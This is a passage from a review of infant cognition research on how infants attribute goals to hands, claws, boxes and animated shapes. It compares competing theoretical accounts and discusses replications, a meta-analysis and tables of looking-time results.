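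Csibra and Gergely's group doubted that infants need to identify an agent before they look for a goal. They concluded in *Goal attribution without agency cues* that early reasoning of this kind is "not a cue-based but a principle-based theory". In a later experiment, 12-month-olds still saw a goal in a ball's movement after another ball had visibly knocked it into motion, although they were less likely to if there was a delay between the knock and the movement. Cues of agency seem to make infants more likely to see a goal, but don't seem to be necessary. The two camps now disagree less, since Csibra and Gergely accept that variation in behaviour, which looks like choice, is reliably linked to whether infants attribute goals.

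Researchers who hold this view still disagree about whether infants' expectations involve attributing mental states. Baillargeon and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent watched someone cover two identical toys, one with a transparent cover and one with an opaque cover. Sixteen-month-olds, who could see neither toy, expected the agent to reach for the one she could see, although both were equally easy to get. This is good evidence that infants of that age consider what an agent sees. It doesn't settle whether six-month-olds attribute mental states to a box when they expect it to take a direct route, and Csibra and Gergely argue that results like the one with the box can't settle this on their own.

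### If the principles are so general, why did the claw fail?

The six-month-olds in Woodward's study treated a mechanical claw differently from a hand, which is a problem for a principle that is supposed to apply even to circles and boxes. Supporters reply that infants saw too little evidence that the claw was an agent. It made one fixed movement towards one toy, and Baillargeon and colleagues don't count repetition as evidence of agency, since a ceiling fan also repeats its movements. A claw that enters from offstage may also look as if another agent is operating it. In a study by Luo and Baillargeon, five-month-olds treated a box as an agent, but not when it had a handle that extended offstage. Király and colleagues (2003) likewise argue that infants failed to see unfamiliar actions as goal-directed because the displays lacked a conspicuous effect and equifinality, which means reaching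 the same end by different routes as circumstances change.

These explanations are reasonable, but the hand in Woodward's experiment also made one fixed movement and came in from the side. To explain why infants succeeded with the hand, Baillargeon and colleagues add that infants quickly learn which features usually go with agency, such as faces, fur and human form. They can then recognise a familiar agent without evidence of control. This is plausible, though it gives experience a larger part in the result that started the debate. Infants could get this experience just by watching people, without acting themselves.

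Premack and Premack also worried that the principles rule out inefficient agents, since something has to be efficient before infants see it as having a goal. They imagined one ball that jumps higher than it needs to and another that turns somersaults on the way, and complained that no theory could predict which of these balls infants would accept as goal-directed.

Liu and Spelke (2017) tested six-month-olds with something close to the high jump. The infants watched an agent jump high even though its barrier was behind it. A low barrier then appeared in its way, and the infants looked longer if it kept jumping high than if it switched to a lower jump. They evidently expected it to save effort, although they had only seen it waste effort. Other infants, tested with no barrier in the way, looked about equally at the high and low jumps. This makes the 1995 explanation of the control group doubtful,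 at least in its strict form, because infants still expected the wasteful agent to be efficient in some situations. Liu and Spelke suggest that infants assume all agents minimise effort and suspend the assumption only in the setting where an agent has broken it.

The Bayesian version can account for either result by assigning a lower b to a careless agent or a special goal to one that seems to like jumping. This flexibility helps describe real behaviour but makes the model easy to fit after the fact, because almost any action is efficient for an agent whose goal is to perform exactly that action. The model's predictions can be proved wrong only if researchers decide beforehand which goals are likely and how much effort each action takes.

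### What the view predicts

If infants did not encode the claw's goal because it lacked the right cues, adding those cues should make them encode it, even with no training and no change in the claw's appearance. Gergely and Csibra would expect an efficient detour to help infants see a goal even when something else has set the object moving. On the agent-detection account, infants should not attribute a goal to an object, however efficient its path, when they have clear evidence that somebody else is controlling it.

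The view also predicts that three-month-olds who have never grasped anything will expect a reach to be efficient, if they can follow the display. Success would show that infants don't need practice at reaching to form this expectation, but not that they are born with the principle, because they have already had three months of watching people.

The probabilistic version also predicts how surprising a detour should be. With b at 0.5 and a straight path costing 10, a detour costing 12 is about 2.7 times less likely than the straight path, and one costing 14 is about 7.4 times less likely, so infants should find the longer detour more surprising. An infant who knew only that agents take the shortest path would have no reason to find one detour more surprising than the other.

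Infants' own actions could still matter on this view. Csibra and Gergely expect infants to learn how much effort different actions take and what bodies can do, both by moving and by watching. Practice would improve their estimates of effort without giving them the idea of a goal. A training effect would count against the view only if untrained infants failed even when the display included all the cues they should need on this view.

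## The view that looking reflects effects and associations

Researchers on all sides accept that infants are good at learning which things go together. On the association view, if this learning can produce the results of the two-object reaching task, there is no need to suppose that infants have any idea of a goal.

Uithol and Paulus (2014), in *What do infants understand of others' action?*, argue that the term "action understanding" covers several processes of association and prediction, which generally do not lead infants to attribute an intention to anyone. An infant might expect a hand to keep moving in the same direction, to go where it went last time, or to end up on a particular toy. Any of these can look like understanding to an adult. But an infant could do one without the others, so two experiments on "action understanding" may measure different things.

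Gerson and Woodward and Csibra and Gergely also do without such attributions, but they all think infants relate the reach and the toy as means and end. On the association view, infants have only learned that the reach and the toy occur together.

### Novelty without agents

Heyes (2014), in *False belief in infancy*, proposes the simplest version of this view. She mainly challenges studies of false belief, which test whether infants realise that someone can be wrong about where an object is. She argues that infants in these experiments look longer at events whose colours, shapes and movements differ most from what they took in earlier, a difference she calls "low-level novelty". The relevant features include those that infants remember or expect, such as the look of a toy they know is inside a closed box, as well as those they can see. The attention, learning and memory processes involved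 are not specific to reasoning about agents, and other animals have them too.

One of Heyes's examples closely resembles the two-object reaching task. Thirteen-month-olds watched an animated caterpillar turn towards a piece of cheese, and the experimenters then swapped the positions of the cheese and an apple. When the screens in front of the food were short, infants looked longer if the caterpillar took its old path to the apple than if it took a new path to the cheese. When the screens were tall, infants looked for about the same time at both. The experimenters thought infants were considering what the caterpillar could see. Heyes points out that the tall screens also hid most of the food from the infants. On her account, a change of food was more noticeable than a brief turn to the other side when the screens were short, but the two changes were about equally noticeable when the screens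 were tall.

The same explanation works for a hand and two toys. Timing starts only when the reach is over, so throughout the measured period infants are looking at a hand resting on a bear or a ball. The hand's position still shows which side it went to, but a new combination of hand and toy may simply be more noticeable than a hand on a new side.

This explanation depends on how noticeable each change is to infants, and without a separate measure of that, it could fit either result. It also needs an extra assumption to explain the results with the rod in Woodward's study, which touched the toys much as the hand did. The assumption could be that infants stared at the rod and took in less about the toy. Heyes suggests settling such questions by comparing agents with inanimate objects that make matching movements, while checking that infants pay equal attention to both.

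### Learned links between movements and effects

Elsner and Adam (2021), in *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events*, describe a richer kind of learning. They divide an action into a starting state (a hand away from a toy), a movement, and an end state (the hand on the toy, perhaps lifting it). Each time infants see or perform such a sequence, they store its features and learn which ones tend to follow others. Over time they build an "event schema", a general memory of how events of that type unfold.

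Once the schema is strong enough, the sight of a hand starting to move activates it, and the activation spreads along the learned links to the end state. The infant then looks at the toy before the hand gets there. An infant seeing a claw for the first time has few such links, so it has to follow the claw to see what happens.

Elsner and Adam offer this as a way to combine the other explanations rather than replace them. Infants' own movements contribute motor commands and sensations to the schema, and agency cues such as self-propelled movement add to its visible features. But the mechanism does not require infants to think that the hand moves in order to get the toy. The association view can therefore use it to explain in detail how infants could look where they do without having that idea.

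Some of the evidence Elsner and Adam review fits this account better than it fits a strict own-action view. Twelve-month-olds who watch someone eat from a spoon look ahead to the mouth, and how well they do this is related to their experience of being fed by other people. In another study, 12-month-olds looked ahead when a hand reached for a large object but only followed the hand when the object was small, although the hand had the same shape both times. If infants simply understood that reaches are aimed at objects, the object's size shouldn't matter much. A large object may activate the schema more strongly, though Elsner and Adam also point out that infants themselves reach for small objects more slowly and with more visual checking.

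If this account is right, infants can learn a good deal by watching, as long as what they see includes the right features. They should also be able to predict a strange movement once they have seen its effect, even if the movement is inefficient or unlike anything they can do themselves. Experimenters have tested this by adding conspicuous effects to odd actions.

### Taking away the second toy

The simplest association in the two-object task would be between the hand and the toy. An infant who has repeatedly seen a hand on the bear might look longer at a hand on the ball just because that pairing is new. Researchers test this with a one-object control, in which only the bear is on the stage during habituation. The ball then takes the bear's old place, the bear moves to the other side, and infants see the usual new-goal and new-path trials.

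These infants have seen the hand and the bear together just as often as infants in the standard task. If the pairing alone produced the result, they should also look longer at the new-goal event, but they typically look about equally at both events. Luo and Baillargeon first reported this equal looking in 2005, with five-month-olds who watched a self-propelled box. Other experiments have found it at ages from three and a half to twelve and a half months, with human and non-human agents. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* explains that the control also tests whether infants simply prefer watching the new-goal event, since that preference should appear whether or not the second toy was there earlier.

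An association theorist could reply that the ball in the one-object version is new to infants and is on the stage in both test events. Infants might stare at it wherever the hand goes, which would hide any difference in looking between the events. A variation on the control makes this less likely. Infants see both toys throughout habituation, but the agent can see only one. They again fail to look longer at the new goal, although neither toy is new to them. Their looking seems to depend on whether the agent had two toys to choose from, which is hard to explain by what the infants themselves have seen.

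This is one of ten findings that Scott and Baillargeon (2014), in *How fresh a look?*, list in reply to Heyes. Another is that infants do not look longer at the new goal when the two toys are of the same kind, such as two trucks that look different. If low-level novelty drove their looking, they should look longer here too. Infants also expect an agent to reach for a toy that she has only looked at intently, provided her hands were busy holding a cup. These infants had no earlier pairing of hand and toy to remember.

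Other findings on the list are easier to explain by association. In an experiment described in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, thirteen-month-olds looked equally long at both test events when a different person did the reaching. This suggests that infants treat a goal as belonging to one person, but they might just as well have linked the toy with the first person's appearance.

Scott and Baillargeon call the evidence against low-level novelty overwhelming. That is too strong, because in six of the ten findings infants showed no preference, which can happen for many reasons. Still, Heyes herself says a rival explanation should cover the full range of results in a unified way, and it is hard to see how hers would explain the findings with the trucks, the hidden toy and the busy hands without a separate assumption for each.

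### Goals or preferences?

Luo and Baillargeon thought infants in the one-object version took the only object available to be the agent's goal, but learned nothing about the agent's preferences. The infants therefore had no expectation about what the agent would do when a second object appeared.

Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, doubted this because it would make goals almost useless for predicting behaviour. Suppose an infant sees one person chasing another, and the two run into a crowd. The infant could no longer expect the chase to continue, because the chaser might prefer somebody in the crowd. Hernik and Southgate suggested that infants in the one-object version had never attributed a goal, because the agent merely repeated an action and did not choose one toy over another, as it does when there are two.

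To find out, they kept the single object but gave infants a different sign of a goal, an efficient detour. Nine-month-olds, 16 in each of three groups, watched an animated red block approach an object four times. For the first group, the block went round a wall that stood in its way. The second group saw the same curved path with no wall, and the third saw it with a wall too short to require such a wide detour. A second object then appeared where the first had been. Looking times are in seconds.

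| What infants saw first | New-goal trial | New-path trial | Infants who looked longer at the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour round a wall | 10.76 | 7.38 | 12 of 16 |
| Same path, no wall | 5.10 | 5.99 | 7 of 16 |
| Same path, wall too short to require it | 7.55 | 9.72 | 8 of 16 |

Only the first group looked reliably longer at the new goal. These infants expected the block to keep approaching its old target although they had no evidence of its attitude toward the new one, which is good evidence against the preference explanation. Hernik and Southgate conclude that in the standard task infants see a goal because the reach is selective, and that repetition isn't enough. They acknowledge that the older explanation could still hold if infants without the extra sign attribute a vaguer goal (to approach an object) rather than a specific one (to approach this object).

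The experiment is also a problem for a simple association view. All three groups saw the block take the same path and stop beside the same object equally often, so on that view they should have linked the block and the object equally strongly. The difference between the groups came from whether the wall made the detour necessary, as the general-principles view predicts. But the groups were small, and the contrasts between the first group and the other two only just reached significance (p = 0.038 and 0.048). The first group may also have formed stronger links because it paid more attention, since it looked somewhat longer on average than the no-wall group during the early trials, although this difference could easily be chance.

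### Surprise and visual novelty

Heyes's account raises the wider question of whether infants are responding to anything beyond a visual change when they look longer at an event that researchers expect to surprise them. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) addressed this question in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, a preregistered meta-analysis. Following a plan they had published in advance, they pooled the results of 76 studies of what infants expect of objects and agents, with 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. For 60 of the studies, they also had data from individual infants, which they combined in a mega-analysis.

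They calculated two differences from each study:

conceptual novelty = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

perceptual novelty = looking at the expected event − looking at the last habituation trial

The second measure works because even the expected event usually contains something visually new. In the two-object task, the expected event is the new-path trial and the unexpected event is the new-goal trial. Applied roughly to the 12-month-olds who watched a bare hand in Guajardo and Woodward's study, the formulas give 2.7 seconds of conceptual novelty and no perceptual novelty.

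| | Average difference in looking | Standardised effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual novelty | 2.1 seconds | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.37) |
| Perceptual novelty | 1.7 seconds | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |

The effects of perceptual and conceptual novelty were about the same size. The effect of perceptual novelty was larger when researchers had habituated infants than when they had shown every infant a fixed number of trials, but the effect of conceptual novelty was not. The effect of conceptual novelty was smaller in studies of older infants, while that of perceptual novelty did not vary with age. If one process sensitive to visual change produced both effects, the same conditions should strengthen or weaken both. Kunin and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of novelty influence looking independently.

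The true effect of conceptual novelty may be somewhat smaller than 0.29. One test for publication bias suggested that small studies with weak or negative results were missing, although another found no sign of this. Even so, the results make it unlikely that looking-time findings in general are just noise.

They are weaker evidence about what produces the surprise. "Conceptual" here means that an event violated an expectation the researchers thought infants would have, and infants could form such an expectation by learning that hands that go to the bear keep going to it. Heyes's account also allows for expected features. So the analysis counts against the idea that infants respond only to visible changes, but is compatible with Elsner and Adam's learned schemas.

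### Two replications with different results

Woodward's looking-time result itself has held up in a larger group of infants. In *6- to 8-month-old infants' understanding of goal-directed actions is unaffected*, Witt, Exner and colleagues preregistered a study of 88 infants to test whether mild stress makes infants interpret a reach by its movement rather than its goal. After a stressful or neutral experience, the infants watched videos of a hand grasping one of two objects. Across both groups, they looked longer when the hand took its old path to the other object.

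The infants' looking at test did not differ reliably with stress, but it is unclear how stressed they were. Parents rated infants in the stress group as more stressed, but levels of the stress hormone cortisol in saliva did not differ between the groups. This uncertainty affects the conclusion about stress more than the replication, because the infants as a whole still responded to the change of object.

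Attempts to show that infants use a goal to *predict* a reach have been less successful. Cannon and Woodward (2012) showed 11-month-olds a hand that took the same one of two objects three times. The objects then changed places, and the hand set out again but stopped before it turned towards either one. Eye tracking showed that the infants tended to look next at the object the hand had taken before, in its new place, as if they expected the hand to go there. Infants who watched a claw instead of a hand did not show this tendency.

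In *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019) could not repeat this result in six experiments at two laboratories, with 178 infants aged 11 or 12 months. In the first laboratory, they began with an animated fish and changed the display step by step until it closely matched Cannon and Woodward's. The table shows how often the infants looked ahead to each place after the objects had moved.

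| Display | Infants | Looks to the old place | Looks to the old goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish that passes behind a screen | 24 | 51 | 28 |
| Fish in full view | 24 | 47 | 37 |
| Human hand with animated toys | 32 | 65 | 45 |
| Same, with the original timing | 32 | 83 | 36 |
| Newly filmed copy of the original | 32 | 66 | 44 |

The sixth experiment, in the second laboratory, used both a hand and an animated pig. Across all six experiments, infants looked ahead to the old place 423 times and to the old goal 258 times. FORRT's *Infants generate goal-based action predictions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat Cannon and Woodward's study.

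These experiments give good reason to doubt the original finding, but they are weaker evidence that infants expect a *hand* to repeat its path. Counting every look gives extra weight to infants who looked ahead more often. When Ganglmayer and colleagues compared the infants' average scores, the preference for the old place was reliable in only one of the four experiments with a hand. In the newly filmed copy, infants were at chance on Cannon and Woodward's own measure.

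The task may also be a poor test of whether anyone understands a goal. Adults know that people reach for things they want, yet the 35 adults who watched the same displays in the second laboratory also looked ahead to the old place when they watched the hand, although with the pig they looked first towards its old goal. Ganglmayer and colleagues suggest that a hand seen from above, with no person attached, may be too far removed from ordinary life. Some studies that showed the whole person reaching found that infants looked ahead to the goal.

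### Looking afterwards and looking ahead

The two replications disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different abilities. An infant who looks at a finished reach has all the information and several seconds to compare the result with what happened before. An infant who looks ahead must remember which toy the hand took, find that toy in its new place and look away from the moving hand, all before seeing where the hand is going.

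Daum and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, found this difference within the same infants. They showed 24 nine-month-olds an animated fish that swam behind a screen and came out towards one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, 19 of the infants looked longer when the fish went to the new toy. Only six, all among those 19, had looked ahead to the old toy on the first test trial, when they did not yet know where the fish would come out.

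In a second experiment, the nine-month-olds looked ahead to the old goal on 25 per cent of trials and to the old place on 48 per cent. For three-year-olds the figures were 58 and 27 per cent, closer to the adults' 59 and 15 per cent. Children evidently notice a change of goal at a much younger age than they use a goal for prediction in this task.

The two abilities may still be related. Gredebäck, Lindskog and colleagues (2018), in *Action Prediction Allows Hypothesis Testing via Internal Forward Models*, found that six-month-olds who were better at predicting actions tended to show more surprise when a social interaction turned out oddly. They propose that infants learn by checking their predictions against what happens, for example when they expect a spoon to go to someone's mouth and it goes to a bowl instead.

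The hand or fish had always gone to the same place and the same toy. The association view can therefore explain why infants look to the old place, but frequency alone cannot explain why they rely on the place when they look ahead and on the toy when they look afterwards. Daum and colleagues speculate that looking ahead draws mainly on a brain pathway that processes where things are, and looking afterwards on one that processes what they are. If so, infants store both the place and the toy, but at first they cannot use the toy's identity quickly enough to predict where the hand will go.

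## When infants attribute goals to claws, boxes and shapes

Six-month-olds who watched Woodward's mechanical claw take a toy showed no sign of tracking which toy it took. Experimenters have since rerun the two-object reaching task with claws, rods, boxes, ovals and gloved hands, adding features the original claw lacked. If infants need to see a human hand or body, that supports the own-action view, though they might also have learned about hands by watching people. Evidence that infants attribute goals to a box that behaves suitably would support the general-principles view.

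*The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) sorts the signs that infants might use into three kinds. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* (Hamlin and Baron, 2014) gives a similar list that also includes interaction.

| Kind of sign | Examples | What infants might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Human appearance and movement | eyes, face, hands, facial expressions | this is a person |
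| Self-propelled movement | starting to move by itself, abrupt changes of speed or direction | this is an agent |
| Adjustment to the situation | equifinality, efficient routes, a change of course when the surroundings change | this action has a goal |
| Interaction | taking turns with someone, visibly changing something nearby | this is an agent |

Infants may attribute goals to an object because of how it behaves, and these behavioural signs are called agency cues. The main alternative explanation is that infants rely on whether it looks human. Biro and colleagues think infants start out with separate ideas of a person, an agent and a goal-directed action, and gradually learn that the three usually go together.

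### A hand in a gold glove

A claw doesn't move the way a hand does, so Guajardo and Woodward looked for a way to change the hand's appearance without changing its movement. The actor wore a metallic gold glove, which hid her skin, but her hand kept its shape and grasped the toy normally.

In the first experiment, infants saw only the gloved hand and a sleeve. In the second, they first spent five minutes in the waiting room with the gloved woman, who handed them toys and played with puzzles. In the third, she sat behind the toys, visible from the waist up. She greeted the infant at the start of each trial and looked at the toy as she took it. Looking times are in seconds.

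| What infants saw | Age | Infants | New-path trials | New-goal trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand only | 7 months | 16 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Gloved hand only | 12 months | 16 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Gloved hand, after meeting the woman | 7 months | 20 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Gloved hand, after meeting the woman | 12 months | 20 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Gloved woman in view | 7 months | 20 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Gloved woman in view | 9 months | 20 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
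| Gloved woman in view | 12 months | 20 | 6.5 | 8.7 |

Only the 9- and 12-month-olds who could see the woman looked reliably longer at the new goal. The glove doesn't seem to have distracted infants or put them off, because they looked at the gloved hand for about as long overall as other infants looked at the bare one.

In the second experiment, 11 infants looked at the gloves for unusually long and kept looking back and forth between the gloves and the woman's face. At test, these infants looked at the new goal for 7.5 seconds and the new path for 4.8 seconds, while the rest showed no preference. Perhaps the 11 had worked out that the gloved hands were the woman's. But their preference just missed significance, and Guajardo and Woodward made this comparison only after noticing how much infants varied.

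In the third experiment, the woman's voice and gaze, as well as her body, may have helped infants understand the glove, so it is hard to say exactly what they needed.

The results count against the idea that infants identify agents by movement alone, because the gloved hand moved just like a bare one. They are also hard to explain by strict direct matching. If seeing a grasp activates the infant's own program for grasping, a glove shouldn't matter. A defender could say that infants have to recognise a hand before they can match its movement, but then matching depends partly on appearance. The association view explains the results more easily, since a hand in a gold glove shares fewer features with the hands infants have seen before.

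Supporters of the general-principles view can point out that the arm came in from offstage and made the same reach every time, so infants had little besides its appearance to judge by. The 12-month-olds who saw a gloved human hand did not attribute a goal to it, but infants of the same age did attribute one to a faceless circle jumping over a barrier. The circle's behaviour was far more informative than the hand's, even though the circle looked much less human.

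### Actions that move the toy

In Woodward's displays, the hand or claw reached the toy and then nothing happened. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, thought this was part of the problem. People rarely grasp something just to hold it, and a visible result may help infants distinguish the goal of an action from the movement that leads to it.

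Király and colleagues explain infants' success with the bare hand in a similar way. Six-month-olds have often seen a hand pick something up and carry it off, so they expect a grasped toy to move with the hand. In the new-path trial, the hand and the original toy appear together in a new place, as the infants expected, so they look for less time. Király and colleagues defend the general-principles view, but this explanation relies heavily on remembered links between grasps and their results, much as the association view does.

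To test the idea, they returned to the action that infants had failed to understand in Woodward's 1999 study. The actor lowered the back of her hand onto a toy, but this time she also pushed it to another spot. Of the 16 infants at each age, 14 ten-month-olds and 12 eight-month-olds looked longer when the hand pushed the other toy, but only seven six-month-olds did.

The six-month-olds' looking rose on both kinds of test trial, so they had noticed that something was different. Király and colleagues suspected the toys, which were similar in size, colouring and texture and differed clearly only in shape. Infants this young may not be able to use one feature to work out which toy is which after both have been out of sight. Bianca Jovanovic and colleagues ran another version with toys that also differed in pattern and texture, and six-month-olds then looked longer at the new goal. The similarity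 of the toys is a sensible explanation of the earlier failure, but that failure may not need much explaining, because the difference between the age groups in the first study was well within chance.

Woodward suggested a simpler explanation for the positive results. Only one toy had moved during habituation, so infants might just have been surprised to see the other one move. Jovanovic and colleagues had evidence against this. They showed six-month-olds a claw that grasped one toy and carried it to a new place. The other toy did not move during habituation, but the infants did not look longer when the claw later moved it.

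The claw experiment also shows that a visible effect isn't enough by itself at this age. It helped six-month-olds make sense of an unfamiliar hand action but not a claw's. Király and colleagues think this is because infants have seen hands act in many different ways and already regard them as agents, but have no such knowledge of claws. People who hold the own-action view could instead attribute the difference to infants having hands of their own. The experiments are consistent with both explanations.

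Information about a tool's effects may become more useful to infants as they get older. *A Claw is Like My Hand* (Gerson and Woodward, 2012) describes a study by Hofer and colleagues (2005) in which this information helped 12-month-olds, but not nine-month-olds, see the use of a new tool as goal-directed.

When a claw always moves the same way, infants also seem to learn to expect that movement. In Jovanovic's study, they looked for unusually long the first time the claw took a new path to the old toy. Robson and Kuhlmeier note that in Woodward's original work, infants looked longer when a rod took a new path than when it touched a new toy.

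Csibra, Gergely and Brockbank found something similar with an animated shape that kept taking the same route to its target even though a better one was open. When the researchers changed the layout, 12-month-olds looked longer if the shape switched to a new, more efficient route than if it carried on as before. The infants seem to have decided that it was the kind of thing that just repeats its movements. If infants think of a claw this way, they are quite reasonably treating it like a machine rather than failing to understand its action.

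### Boxes and rods that vary their approach

*Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (Luo and Baillargeon, 2005) tested whether young infants attribute goals only to people or also to a box that moves by itself. The infants were five months old, the youngest age at which infants were then known to attribute goals to people.

The infants did attribute a goal to the box. According to Király and colleagues' description of an early report of this work, the box started moving by itself, moved irregularly, and reached the same one of two objects by different routes. After the objects changed places, infants looked longer when the box went to the other object. This is strong evidence against the idea that infants of this age attribute goals only to human hands. The result is also hard to explain by direct matching, because infants have no motor program for sliding like a box.

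Self-propulsion probably isn't enough to explain why infants attributed a goal to the box, although it is the obvious explanation. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* lists studies in which simple self-started movement was neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to see a goal or a social cause. Most of this evidence comes from control conditions, so it has attracted little attention.

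Infants do draw other conclusions from self-propulsion. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, five-month-olds who had seen a box move by itself were not surprised when it reversed direction, stayed still when something hit it, or hung in mid-air. Infants were surprised by these events if they had seen the box move only when a hand pushed it. So they seem to have thought the self-moving box had some force of its own. But a thing can have its own source of power without having a goal, as a wind-up toy does.

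Biro and Leslie (2007) tested combinations of cues. According to Biro and colleagues, the older infants, aged up to 12 months, attributed a goal to a wooden rod if it moved by itself and had a conspicuous effect on a toy. Six-month-olds did so only if the rod also varied its approach. Gerson and Woodward add that the younger infants needed to see many cues in the test trials as well as beforehand. In an early version of this work, a paper tube poked one of two toys from different angles and in slightly different places, and the toy swayed when touched. Infants of six, nine and 12 months all tended to look longer when the tube later poked the other toy.

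Variation also mattered for the six-and-a-half-month-olds who watched a box go round an obstacle. *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* describes that experiment, which was a response to an earlier report suggesting that infants this young attribute goals only to humans and human-like things.

On the general-principles view, variation matters because it shows that the agent can change what it does to achieve the same goal. A simpler possibility is that infants store whatever stays constant. If a rod comes from a different angle each time, the toy is one of the few things that stay the same, so infants would store it and look longer at a new toy, without thinking of it as a goal.

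The one-object control makes it less convincing that infants simply store whichever feature stays constant. When a self-propelled box approaches a lone object, that object is constant too, yet infants don't then look longer when the box approaches a new goal. If they were simply storing the constant feature, they shouldn't need to see a second object that the box ignores.

One study with this control that Hernik and Southgate cite, by Yuyan Luo (2011), found that three-month-olds attribute goals to a non-human agent when it has two objects to choose between. This is a serious difficulty for the own-action view, because infants of that age cannot yet reach for and grasp things. They do look at things, suck and swipe, but they have little goal-directed action of their own to compare with the agent's. They may have learned about goals by watching people, but they would still have done so before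 learning to grasp. Because this is a single study with very young infants, it needs to be replicated more than most.

### Objects that take turns

Biro and colleagues report that in Shimizu and Johnson's 2004 study, infants encoded the goal of a faceless, beeping oval only when it moved by itself, responded to a partner in conversation and also rotated on its axis. To adults, at least, the rotation looked like the oval turning away from one toy and choosing the other. The experiment therefore combines a cue to agency with a cue to choice, so it doesn't show that conversation alone is enough for infants to attribute a goal.

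The infants in these studies watched the oval talk to somebody else. Beier and Carey (2013) found at both ages they tested that such an exchange influences infants more if it can be seen as a social interaction. They think it works differently when something responds to the infant directly. Earlier research had suggested that infants then rely only on whether its responses depend on their own behaviour. An infant watching others interact doesn't have that information first-hand and seems to need more context.

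These results favour the version of the general-principles view in which infants first recognise an agent and then look for its goal. Gergely and Csibra's version explains them less directly, because a conversation with the experimenter doesn't make the oval's path to the toy any more efficient.

Infants may have learned the turn-taking cue from people, however. Guajardo and Woodward cite evidence that six-month-olds already expect people, but not inanimate objects, to take part in conversations. Meltzoff could also argue that an oval that takes turns is "like me" in one respect, because infants themselves take turns with adults. This resemblance would be much looser than a shared map of the body, and many things that look nothing like an infant would share it.

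### A claw that shuts the box

Hamlin and Baron got six-month-olds to treat a claw as an agent without changing how it grasped a toy. They showed infants a puppet scene in which a horse tried to open a clear box with a toy inside. On the horse's fifth attempt, a claw rose up and either helped open the lid or pushed it shut. Infants saw the scene twice, and then the same claw appeared in the two-object reaching task.

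There were 20 infants in each group. Those who had seen the claw shut the box attributed a goal to its later reaches, but those who had seen it help did not. Both claws had risen without a visible hand, moved the lid and joined in with what the horse was doing, so the difference can't come from the number of agency cues. Hamlin and Baron also ran control experiments with a brown claw in place of the horse, and concluded that the bad outcome had made the difference, not a physical feature of the claw's movement.

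Adults have a similar bias. When guessing whether an agent or chance produced an outcome in a game, they tend to attribute bad outcomes to an agent and good or neutral ones to chance. Neither the own-action view nor the efficiency principle predicts this bias in infants. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the unhelpful claw was easier to compare with a hand, or that its later reaches were more efficient.

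The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Hamlin and Baron tested 16 infants in each group, found a marginal difference between the groups, and then added four more to each. They disclose this, but checking the results before deciding to test more infants makes a false positive more likely. Their main analysis also had to account for the side of the stage where the claw had grasped a toy, which affected infants' looking for unexplained reasons. Infants had also looked longer after the puppet scene if the claw had shut the box (8.1 seconds against 4.5), so they may have learned more about that claw. However, attention no longer differed reliably by the time the claw started grasping toys.

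If the result holds up, it addresses one defence of the association account. Gerson and Woodward (2009) argue that infants who merely linked a moving thing with the toy it touched should respond the same way to a hand and a claw. An association theorist can answer that claws are unfamiliar and distracting. That answer doesn't work here, because both groups saw a claw make the same grasps, and only the claw's earlier actions differed.

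### Who has to start the movement?

If infants attribute goals only to things they recognise as agents, they should respond differently to an object that moves by itself and one that something else sets in motion. Huang, He and Chiang (2025), in *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects*, tested this with 48 infants, who watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach a toy. In one condition the circle launched itself, and in the other a rod launched it, but the circles otherwise moved identically. The experimenters then moved the toy and put a new one in its old place.

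In both conditions, the infants looked longer again when the circle's goal changed to the new toy. They had never seen the circle choose between toys, because the second toy appeared only at test. This fits the finding in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* that infants can attribute a goal to an agent that takes an efficient detour, even if they haven't seen it make a choice.

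The result supports Gergely and Csibra's claim that infants can see a goal in an efficient movement without evidence that the object started moving by itself. But both circles jumped over an obstacle, which most things don't do after a push, so infants could have taken the jump as a sign that the circle controlled its own movement. A sample of this size could also easily have missed a modest difference between the conditions.

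Biro and colleagues drew a slightly different conclusion from their own two experiments. They think infants do not at first expect only self-propelled things to have goals, but "quickly develop such expectations". The 12-month-olds who watched a rod launch a circle evidently didn't apply that rule strictly. Infants may treat self-propulsion as evidence of a goal, but not require it when the rest of the movement is clear enough.

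This would also help explain why five-month-olds stopped treating Luo and Baillargeon's box as an agent when it had a handle extending offstage. Someone might have been using the handle to move the box the whole way, whereas the rod only started the circle moving. The two experiments differ in too many other ways, including the infants' ages, to show that this is the reason.

### Extending an understanding of hands

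People who hold the own-action view can accept that infants attribute goals to boxes and claws. They can say, as Gerson does in *Sharing and comparing*, that infants' understanding of goals starts out narrow and that comparing actions broadens it.

Gerson and Woodward tested this with a claw and three groups of 20 seven-month-olds. In one group, the experimenter used the claw to hold out 12 toys, one at a time, and the infants usually grasped each toy while the claw was still holding it. This aligned their grasp with the claw's, which should make the two easier to compare. A second group touched the claw and watched it open and close, with no toy present. A third group watched the claw move the toys across the table.

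The experimenter then used the claw to grasp one of two toys and pushed both towards the infant. She did this six times with different pairs. Infants who had lined up their reaches with the claw's tended to choose the toy it had grasped, but the others did not. Nor did a further control group that had learned to associate the claw with the toys. Ten-month-olds benefited more from taking part than from watching someone else's hand and the claw grasp a toy together.

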